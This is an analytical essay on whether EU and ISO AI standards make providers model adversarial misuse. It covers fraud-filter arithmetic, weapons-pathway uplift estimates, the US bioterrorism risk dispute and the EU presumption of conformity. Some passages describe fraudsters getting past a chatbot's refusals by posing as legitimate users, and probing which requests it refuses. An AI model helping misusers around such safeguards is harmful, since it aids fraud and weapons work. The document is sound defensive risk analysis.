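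The provider would also lack a good way to deal with authorised users who cause harm. Much of security consists of keeping out unauthorised people, but a fraudster with a paid account and a valid password passes these checks. Security specialists call harm by people with legitimate access "insider threat", but the term usually refers to employees who harm their own organisation. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out insiders too.

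The usual methods of detection and repair don't fit such users well either. prEN 18282 describes detection as based on monitoring, including for "deviations from expected operation". But a writing assistant that writes a fraudster a polite demand for payment is operating as expected, since an honest debt collector might ask for the same text. A software patch can usually fix a security hole without getting in honest users' way, whereas a filter that blocks the fraudster's letter would also block the debt collector's. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know more about the customer and the pattern of requests, such as whether an account is writing to hundreds of people on behalf of a collection agency that doesn't exist.

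## Can a generic risk process represent an adversary and a weapons pathway?

A generic risk process can contain a good model of an adversary, but an organisation can follow every step without building one. The process requires the organisation to estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be. For a server failure, a single estimate of likelihood is usually enough. An adversary changes plans in response to safeguards, so the likelihood of an attack depends partly on what the organisation has just done to reduce it. The likelihood of a weapons attack is even harder to estimate, because there are few past cases and an attempt has to succeed at several stages in a row.

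### How an adversary changes the arithmetic

Suppose a fraudster can use the chat assistant from the earlier sections in two ways. He can ask outright for a threatening letter from an invented debt collector, or he can pose as an honest collector and ask for help with the wording. For illustration, assume the first route has a 0.10 probability of getting money out of a victim and the second has 0.08. The company then installs a filter that catches most outright requests and cuts the first route's probability to 0.01.

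How much this helps depends on how fraudsters choose between the routes:

| How fraudsters choose | Success before the filter | Success after the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between the two routes | 0.09 | 0.045 | 50% |
| Always the better route | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Both routes, one after the other | 0.172 | 0.089 | 48% |

If fraudsters split evenly between the two routes, the company can say it has halved the risk. If they always pick the better route, they switch to the second one and their success rate falls by only a fifth. The last row assumes the two tries are independent, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92) before the filter and 1 − (0.99 × 0.92) after it. The filter nearly halves the risk from these persistent fraudsters, but they are still the most successful group.

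A careful company could get this wrong even with good data. Last year's logs may correctly show that half the fraudsters used each route, but that split will stop being accurate once fraudsters notice the filter, which they soon will because the assistant refuses their requests.

The adversary's behaviour can also change which safeguard is best. Suppose the same money could have bought weaker checks that cut both routes to 0.05. An analyst who assumes fraudsters split evenly between the routes would reject this option, since 0.05 is worse than 0.045. But if fraudsters pick the better route, the weaker checks leave a risk of 0.05 instead of 0.08.

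Real criminals are less efficient than this. Some don't know that the second route exists, some stick with what worked before, and some give up after a refusal. If half of them switch to the better route and the rest keep splitting evenly, their overall chance of success after the filter is 0.0625. The filter helps in every case, but the company can't say how much without some assumption about how criminals choose between the routes.

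The company can check its view of fraud because there are many attempts, victims complain, and a shift from one route to the other should show up in the logs. Rare attacks don't provide this feedback. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 20 years, that record is compatible (at 95 per cent confidence) with any rate from zero to about 0.15 a year, or one attack every seven years. This range is too wide to be much use, and it applies only if the future resembles the past, which is doubtful if attackers are getting new tools.

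### A weapons pathway in three stages

A weapons pathway is the sequence of stages an adversary must complete to obtain and use a weapon. If a pathway has three stages, which an adversary completes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. An AI model that helps only with the second stage, raising its probability to 0.3, triples the overall chance to 0.03.

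The added risk depends heavily on which stage the model helps with. Perfect help with the first stage could at most double the overall chance of success, because half of those who try that stage succeed without help. Perfect help with the second could raise the overall chance tenfold, and with the third fivefold. A provider that tests its model's general knowledge of a subject therefore learns little about the risk unless it also knows at which stage people are most likely to fail.

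Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct only if each one is the probability for people who have completed the earlier stages. Suppose half of the people who try are skilled and have a 0.8 chance of completing each of two stages, while the other half have a 0.2 chance. The average for each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true overall chance is 0.34, because four out of five people who reach the second stage are skilled. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to specify who the actors are.

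It also needs the number of attempts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor separately, because AI can both draw more people in and let each of them work faster. Continuing with the three-stage pathway:

| Assumption | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
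|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actors try once each, without the model | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The model helps with the middle stage | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Better odds also attract ten more actors | 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Each actor also tries twice | 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

The model's abilities account for a threefold increase, and its users' behaviour accounts for a further fourfold increase. Tests of the model alone can't measure the effect of users' behaviour.

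Finally, an estimate needs a baseline for comparison. Uplift is how much an AI model raises an adversary's chance of success over what other available tools allow, so the starting figure for the middle stage should include help from textbooks, search engines and rival AI models. If an adversary using those tools had a 0.25 chance of success at that stage, the overall chance without the new model would be 0.025, and the new model would raise it by only a fifth.

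This comparison also has a weakness, because it can miss risk that accumulates across models. If each new model raises the risk by a fifth over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift, yet after five models the risk is about two and a half times as high. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from a baseline with little or no use of AI. A provider that wants to know both its own contribution and the total risk needs both comparisons.

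The generic clauses call for a likelihood and a consequence. A provider could satisfy them by entering "unlikely" and "catastrophic" for a weapon, without considering who would try to build it, how many such people there are, where they would get stuck or what other help they have.

### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

The United States government has faced the same problem. A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defence. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced the first, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of deliberate release.

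The model used an event tree, a diagram that starts with one event and branches at each later step, with a probability on every branch. Engineers developed the method for accidents, such as a pump failing in a nuclear plant. The department applied it to terrorists by asking experts for the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. The tree started with how often a group would launch an attack, and one of its last stages covered possible further attacks.

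The department had also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. An interim report from the National Academies, the council's parent body, warned in 2006 that event trees were not developed to model intelligent adversaries. The council's committee went further in the final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), writing that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

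In the fraud example, an input would be the assumption that half the fraudsters use each route. An output would be a prediction of which route they use, based on what they want, what they know and which filter is in place. The prediction changes when the filter changes, but someone has to revise the assumption. The National Academies report also found that the government's model treated a terrorist's choice as independent of how much damage the attack would do, so a more destructive option was no more attractive to the terrorists in the model.

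The committee suggested three alternatives: a decision model built with ordinary commercial software, a game-theory model, and a three-level model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender reacts. It wanted the department to explore such models "in addition to using event trees".

Many of the committee's other criticisms were that the assessment was too complex. The experts had to give probability distributions over probabilities, although single probabilities would have produced the same result. The model of how a disease spreads needed data that didn't exist for any of the agents. The assessment also contained plain mathematical errors. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

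The Department of Homeland Security (2008) wrote a technical review of the council's draft. It publicly promised to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable", which left it free to decide which ones qualified.

#### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The academic argument was mostly about a formula that multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three. Attackers prefer weak and valuable targets, so threat depends on vulnerability and consequence. Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm.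 In the fraud example, a defender using this method would pick the two weaker checks.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the formula, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". It also argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural or engineered systems in this respect.

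*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes its case with several small examples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who has seen the ranking always picks the middle one, so the two they thought most likely have a probability of zero. In another, the attacker is unsure what will work and chooses whichever attack the experts rank first, so even a random ranking would come true.

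In a third example, the attacker doesn't need to see the defender's analysis. The attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks better to the attacker, so the obvious answer is to put all the protection against plan B.

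But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. The attacker uses B if it will, which has a probability of 0.6, and otherwise turns to A. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting lightly against both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. Although the defender's experts had estimated both chances of success correctly, the formula led to the worse defence because it left out what the attacker would learn.

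This example is the most relevant to AI. Testing a plan against a port or a power station is slow and risky, but a person can try dozens of requests on a chatbot in an evening and learn which ones it refuses. Even if a provider keeps its risk assessment secret, an adversary can learn much of what they need to know from the product's answers.

Brown and Cox also show how past records can mislead. They invented this record of successful attacks:

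| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B succeeds about twice as often as A for both groups. A looks weaker in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it so far, so a defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is the weak point. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, more attacks will succeed. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it can't tell trained specialists from beginners in its logs.

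Ezell and a co-author replied in a letter that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) responded that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts can't consider facts that only the terrorists know.

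Brown and Cox's logic is right. Their examples show that the formula can recommend the wrong defence, but not how often it does so in practice. The question about scale is also fair. A two-level model needs the attacker's aims and options as inputs, and someone has to guess those too. Brown and Cox would rather stop looking for a single correct probability and have the defender list the probabilities that fit what is known, then choose the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. An AI provider could do this without knowing much about its opponents, although it might spend heavily on defending against attacks that nobody was planning.

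### The case for the generic process

A defender of ISO 31000 could accept all these criticisms but argue that they don't apply to the standard. It doesn't prescribe the multiplication formula, event trees or any other way of calculating risk. It sets out the steps of the process, and the organisation chooses which methods to use in them.

Many suitable methods exist. IEC 31010, a companion to ISO 31000, describes several dozen techniques for assessing risk, including scenario analysis, fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks, structured questioning of experts and game theory. Security specialists also use attack trees, which start from the attacker's goal and work back through the ways of reaching it. The fraud example can be drawn as an attack tree with two alternative branches, and the weapons pathway as a single branch with three conditions that must all hold.

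These methods fit easily into the generic steps. At the identification step, a provider can write scenarios and draw an attack tree. At the analysis step, it can ask experts to estimate an adversary's chance of success at each stage, with and without its AI model. When it chooses a treatment, it can work out how an adversary would respond to each safeguard. It can then use monitoring to correct the estimates, and repeat the cycle whenever adversaries change tactics.

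*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The defender models the adversary's decision but remains uncertain about what the adversary wants and knows. Classical game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options, which is rarely true of a chatbot company and the customers who try to misuse its product.

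There is also an argument for leaving the method open. If a standard required a number for every weapons scenario, assessors would supply one even without evidence. The bioterrorism assessment had far more numbers than its data could support, and the committee largely advised simplifying it. ISO 31000 covers risks from exchange rates to floods, so a detailed method for adversaries would be out of place there. Generality is a weaker excuse for ISO/IEC 23894 and prEN 18228, which are specifically about AI, a technology that anyone can misuse.

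### Models of AI misuse with numbers in them

Since 2025, researchers have begun to put such methods to work on AI. The method of Murray and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to a small set using historical data and plausibility.
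2. Split each scenario into the number of actors, attempts per actor per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these without AI.
4. Find measurable signs of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
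6. Combine the answers by simulation, which gives a range of possible harm instead of one number.

For step 5, the experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each answer includes a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. To check that reviewers of the baseline were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

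*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected annual damage. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, so a study of success rates alone would have missed part of the effect.

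Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The method also lowered the average artificially, because the researchers used language models to simulate experts in all nine scenarios, and these sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses.

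In the scenario where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons between factors are probably more useful, because a company can use them to decide which factors to examine.

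The method models an adversary better than a single likelihood does, but still incompletely. It identifies the actors, counts their attempts and compares success with and without AI. However, Murray and colleagues don't yet link the chance of success to the number of people who try, although they expect better odds to attract more people. In the three-stage example, adding that link doubled the expected number of successes. Their choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have happened before, and they recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. Both limitations matter more for weapons than for ordinary cybercrime. They expect the method to work for biological and other weapons, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

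Murray and colleagues also describe other approaches from 2025:

| Work | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | How far AI cuts the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents |
| Righetti | How a hypothetical rise in the number of students with a dangerous laboratory skill would change the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker |
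| Wisakanto and colleagues | Risk in broad bands, from the chance that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows |

The cost approach is better suited to adversaries who adapt, because people tend to choose the easiest route that works. But it requires analysts to express time, money and knowledge in one unit, which is why Murray and colleagues preferred probabilities.

### What it takes to measure one stage

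All these models need evidence on how much AI helps real people, which is expensive to collect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five biology tasks that together model a procedure for producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

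Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and got further through the procedures on average. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

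If this factor applied only to the middle stage of the three-stage example, the overall chance would rise from 0.01 to about 0.014, with a range from 0.007 to 0.026. Even after a trial of this size, a provider couldn't tell whether its model had reduced the risk slightly or more than doubled it. If the factor of 1.4 applied at every stage, the overall chance would be almost 0.03. But the trial doesn't support compounding the factor, because the estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.3, with a similarly wide range.

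The result is weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial covers only part of a pathway, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and it didn't measure how many people would try.

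The trial's results also date quickly. Participants used models from mid-2025, with two newer ones added in the last weeks, and by December 2026 much more capable systems are on the market. A provider that cited the trial as evidence about a current model would be relying on results from older ones. It could still reuse the design and test again whether people struggle to get correct answers out of the models, as the participants did.

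The trial also offers a rare check on expert judgment. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both predictions were too high. The experts also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but participants with AI succeeded slightly less often than those without it. This is only one case, and experts could underestimate the effect of newer models. Still, a risk register filled in by a few experts would probably have contained the same error, and without a trial nothing would have revealed it.

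### What the process permits and what it requires

ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 allow a provider to map the pathway, estimate each stage, run a trial, and choose safeguards by considering how an adversary would respond. They also allow it to record the likelihood as "low" without doing any of this. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 can ask the provider to explain that rating, but no clause requires the explanation to cover the number of actors or what they would do after a refusal.

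A provider that estimates how much its model adds to a risk can still lose that information when it records the risk. Many companies record likelihood in bands, for example from 1 to 10 per cent. In the three-stage example, the AI model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, so the register would show the same band before and after the model's release, although the risk had tripled. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands deliberately, because precise figures would imply more knowledge than anyone has. That is reasonable for the total risk, but a provider that uses bands should record uplift separately, and the international texts leave that decision to the provider.

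It is less clear what prEN 18228 requires. The draft's note on intentional misuse covers at least some adversaries, but the public text doesn't show whether the provider must consider how they would react to its safeguards, or whether a single probability is enough. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets an explicit duty to model such risks.

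## Will any of these standards give general-purpose models a presumption of conformity?

None of the standards now published or in development will give a general-purpose AI model a presumption of conformity. The AI Act provides for such standards, but the Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had still not requested any for models by 21 October 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that companies might have to wait until at least 2030 for legal certainty. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own model could gain a presumption for the system, but would have to show separately that the model complies.

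The Commission's request and the relevant articles of the Act are free to read. Only the first part of EN 18286 is public, in a draft from October 2025, so the final wording may differ.

### How a standard gains legal effect

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, took almost three and a half years to go through the six steps described earlier:

1. **The Commission makes a request.** It first asked for the standard in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC are free to refuse a request, but they accepted.
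2. **JTC 21 writes a draft.** Commission officials attend its meetings as observers without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.
3. **National bodies and the public comment.** The draft for this enquiry is dated October 2025.
4. **National bodies vote on the revised text.** The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
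5. **CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard.** Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption.
6. **The Commission assesses the standard and cites it in the Official Journal.** The legal effect dates from 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

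The Commission described its part in the procedure in a reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dates the reply to 12 February 2026.

In the reply, the European Commission explained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content but can refuse to cite the finished standard. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. prEN 18228 might not meet the first criterion, because it lets providers set their own limits for acceptable risk. But Article 9 of the Act also leaves those limits open, so the Commission has little basis for rejecting the standard because it doesn't set a numerical limit.

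Citation also makes a standard easier for the public to get hold of. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose cited standards but does not think the ruling applies to drafts. If the Commission cites prEN 18228, the public should therefore be able to read what Clause 6.2.2 requires providers to do about misuse.

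### What the presumption covers

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Suppose the recruitment company from the earlier example follows a cited risk-management standard, and an authority suspects that its tool makes discrimination too easy. Without the standard, the company would have to convince the authority that it had met Article 9, but with it, the authority has to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains. The authority might run tests in which managers easily push women down the ranking. If that evidence is strong enough, it rebuts the presumption, and the company has to fix the tool even though it followed the standard.

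Manufacturers that rely on cited standards are presumed to comply, but an authority can rebut that presumption. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman therefore goes too far when it describes these manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant".

Under Article 40(1), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption also applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act and must list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part.

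This annex could determine whether the presumption extends to intentional misuse. Suppose the finished risk-management standard covered Article 9(2)(b), on foreseeable misuse, only for mistakes and shortcuts by ordinary users, and Annex Z stated this limit. A provider that followed the standard would have the presumption for those cases, but would need its own evidence that it had dealt with misuse by criminals. If Annex Z instead claimed full coverage while Clause 6.2.2 barely mentioned criminals, the provider would also have the presumption for criminal misuse, a danger it had hardly examined.

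The Commission's assessment is supposed to catch such a false claim. If the assessment misses it, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object after citation, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An objection affects every provider that relies on the standard, whereas an authority that rebuts the presumption does so for one product.

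If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, Annex Z must also state that the Act's definition prevails. JTC 21's note that misuse can be intentional therefore helps an authority only if it is compatible with Article 3(13).

### What the Act allows and what the Commission requested

Article 40(1) gives the presumption to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. For models, it can cover the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, which include Articles 53 and 55.

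JTC 21 is working on a narrower request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, requests standards in ten areas to support Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. These articles all concern high-risk systems, and the decision does not mention general-purpose models.

| Duties in the Act | Who has them | Has the Commission requested a standard? | Cited standard in December 2026 |
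|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data, cybersecurity and other requirements | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | None |
| Article 17: quality management | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | EN 18286 |
| Article 43: conformity assessment | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | None |
| Article 53: documentation and other general duties | Providers of general-purpose models | No | None |
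| Article 55: systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | No | None |

The decision does not use the word "misuse" either, but a risk-management standard that left misuse out would not meet the request. The section on risk management requires the standard to cover all elements of Article 9 comprehensively, and foreseeable misuse is one of them. This applies even though the general requirements could be read as excluding misuse, since they call for standards that reduce risks arising from the design and development of high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose".

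It is less clear whether the Commission has to request standards for models. Under Article 40(2), it "shall issue, without undue delay" requests covering the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", requests covering the duties for models. One could read this as a duty the Commission is already late in fulfilling. The Commission could reply that "as applicable" lets it judge when a standard for models would be useful. The wording allows either reading, but the second becomes harder to defend the longer the model rules apply without a request.

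### How model providers can show compliance without a standard

Article 55(2) sets out the options for models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a provider may:

- rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published;
- follow a harmonised standard, once there is one, and gain the presumption for whatever duties it covers;
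- show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

Article 53(4) contains the same options for the duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider can use the Code of Practice as evidence of compliance, but this does not shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

Under a literal reading of the first option, a provider can no longer rely on a code once a standard is published, but the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites that standard. For EN 18286, citation came about three months after adoption. Legislators probably did not mean to leave model providers without either a code or a standard to rely on during such a gap, so it would help if a future request for model standards clarified this.

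If harmonised standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These bring the same presumption of conformity and can cover models as well as high-risk systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission may write them only after requesting a standard and not getting an adequate one, for example because the standards bodies refused the request or missed the deadline. The Commission has not requested any standard for models, so it cannot write common specifications for them.

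For high-risk systems, the standards bodies have missed two deadlines, but the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance can help a provider understand the law but does not shift the burden of proof.

### The position of each document

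| Document | Presumption for high-risk systems? | Presumption for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No |
| EN 18286 | Yes, for quality management | No |
| prEN 18228 | For Article 9, if the Commission cites it | No |
| prEN 18282 | For Article 15(5), if the Commission cites it | No |
| Code of Practice | Does not apply to them | No |

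ISO/IEC 23894 does not give a presumption of conformity, even though CEN has adopted it as a European standard, because the Commission did not request it to support the AI Act and has not cited it. The 2025 request allows JTC 21 to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts, but only where they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements. A standard that defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives is unlikely to meet that condition.

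The European Commission applied this test to ISO/IEC 42001 and judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17. Its reply to the Ombudsman gives more specific reasons than its public guidance does. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in the overall objective of their management systems.

New international guidance would also give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission requested and cited a European version. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists ISO/IEC TS 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems, among the texts that SC 42 is developing. The specification might be more useful on misuse than ISO/IEC 23894. None of the JTC 21 projects on the same list has general-purpose models in its title.

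**EN 18286** covers how a provider organises its work, including responsibilities, records, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. According to its scope, it is "primarily intended" for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. A provider that follows it can presume that its quality management system is adequate, but must show by other means that it has found and reduced the right risks. The October 2025 draft lists four such means: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, and the provider's own technical solutions.

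That draft copies the Act's definition of misuse but leaves out the note on intention that appears in prEN 18228. A provider could therefore have a presumption of conformity for its quality management while an authority still disputes whether the provider should have foreseen a particular crime.

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless treats the presumption as available for Article 17. This mismatch is unlikely to affect a provider unless a dispute reaches court.

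### A high-risk system built on the company's own model

prEN 18228 and EN 18286 both use the Act's definition of "provider", which includes a company that develops a general-purpose AI model. A reader could easily conclude that the standards apply to models too. They do not, because the definition only identifies a kind of company, while the scope clauses limit both standards to AI systems.

Many companies develop both models and systems. Suppose a company trains a highly capable model and uses it in a recruitment tool with a chat window for applicants. It also sells thousands of other businesses direct access to the model. The recruitment tool is a high-risk system, and the model falls under Articles 53 and 55. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties for models continue to apply when a company builds its own model into its own product.

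The company follows prEN 18228, which in this example the Commission has already cited. As in the earlier example, the company restricts the hiring criteria and limits the chat window to questions about jobs. After these changes, the recruitment tool's remaining risk may well be acceptable, and the company is presumed to meet the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers.

The model has not changed. Another business's customer can still ask it about dangerous chemicals, because the topic limit exists only in the recruitment tool. Article 55(1) requires the company to test the model with an adversary in mind, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. A good risk file for the recruitment tool contains little information about the model's behaviour outside that tool, the adversarial testing or the systemic risks.

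If the company hired testers to seek harmful answers directly from the model, it can put their results in the recruitment tool's risk file and send them to the Commission. For the model, however, those results are ordinary evidence that the company has to defend. JTC 21 could not change this by adding Article 55 to Annex Z, because the Commission's request does not cover that article.

The same limit applies when one company develops the model and another builds a system on it. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can gain a presumption of conformity for the tool by following the standard, but this doesn't extend to the model's developer.

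### The new dates and the expiry of the request

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The table compares the Act's original dates with the current timetable, as set out by the European Parliament.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement against model providers, including fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
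| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators gave providers of high-risk systems another 12 to 16 months, in part so that they would have standards to follow. Model providers have no standards, yet their duties already apply. This may be partly because model providers have a code of practice, while providers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable.

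Decision C(2025) 3871, the request for high-risk standards, expires on 28 February 2027, 30 days before the planned publication of prEN 18228 on 30 March 2027. The Commission does not appear to have announced an extension.

A harmonised standard is, by definition, one that a European standards body adopts on the basis of a Commission request, so if the request has expired, someone could argue that a later standard has no valid basis. Missing the delivery date is a smaller problem. The decision asked for all the standards by 31 August 2025, and the Commission still cited EN 18286 more than a year later. CEN and CENELEC might also adopt prEN 18228 before the end of February and publish it in March.

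The Commission will most likely extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025 after the first deadline passed. It has a strong reason to, because it delayed parts of its own law to wait for these standards. A replacement would also be a good opportunity to add general-purpose models. Adding them would take longer than changing a date, because the Commission would have to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and other interested groups. CEN and CENELEC would also have to accept the extra work.

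### Should the Commission start on model standards now?

Bertuzzi reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to turn to standards only after testing the Code of Practice and getting feedback from its use. Even if the Commission changes its mind soon, 2030 is a plausible date. EN 18286 took three years and five months from the first request to citation. If the Commission requested a model standard in January 2027 and it took equally long, the presumption would apply from June 2030. This may be optimistic, since the average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

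The case for waiting is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A harmonised standard has to reflect accepted good practice, and little exists yet for measuring how much an AI model helps someone who wants to build a weapon. Even the large biology trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range of uncertainty. A standard written in 2027 might prescribe tests that are of little use for the models of 2030. Bertuzzi also mentions the risk that technical progress and changes in the law will make standards for models irrelevant.

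A weak standard could be worse than none for preventing misuse. At present, a model provider has to show that it has dealt with systemic risk. If the provider followed a cited standard, the Commission would have to show that the provider had not done so, and the provider could use an outdated test as a defence. Companies would gain legal certainty, but that would not by itself make a model harder to misuse.

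There is also a practical reason for delay, since JTC 21 has not finished the standards the Commission has already requested. On 30 September 2025, according to ETUC, the CEN and CENELEC technical board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to that request, so for the time being the committee's experts could not begin a standard for models on their own initiative.

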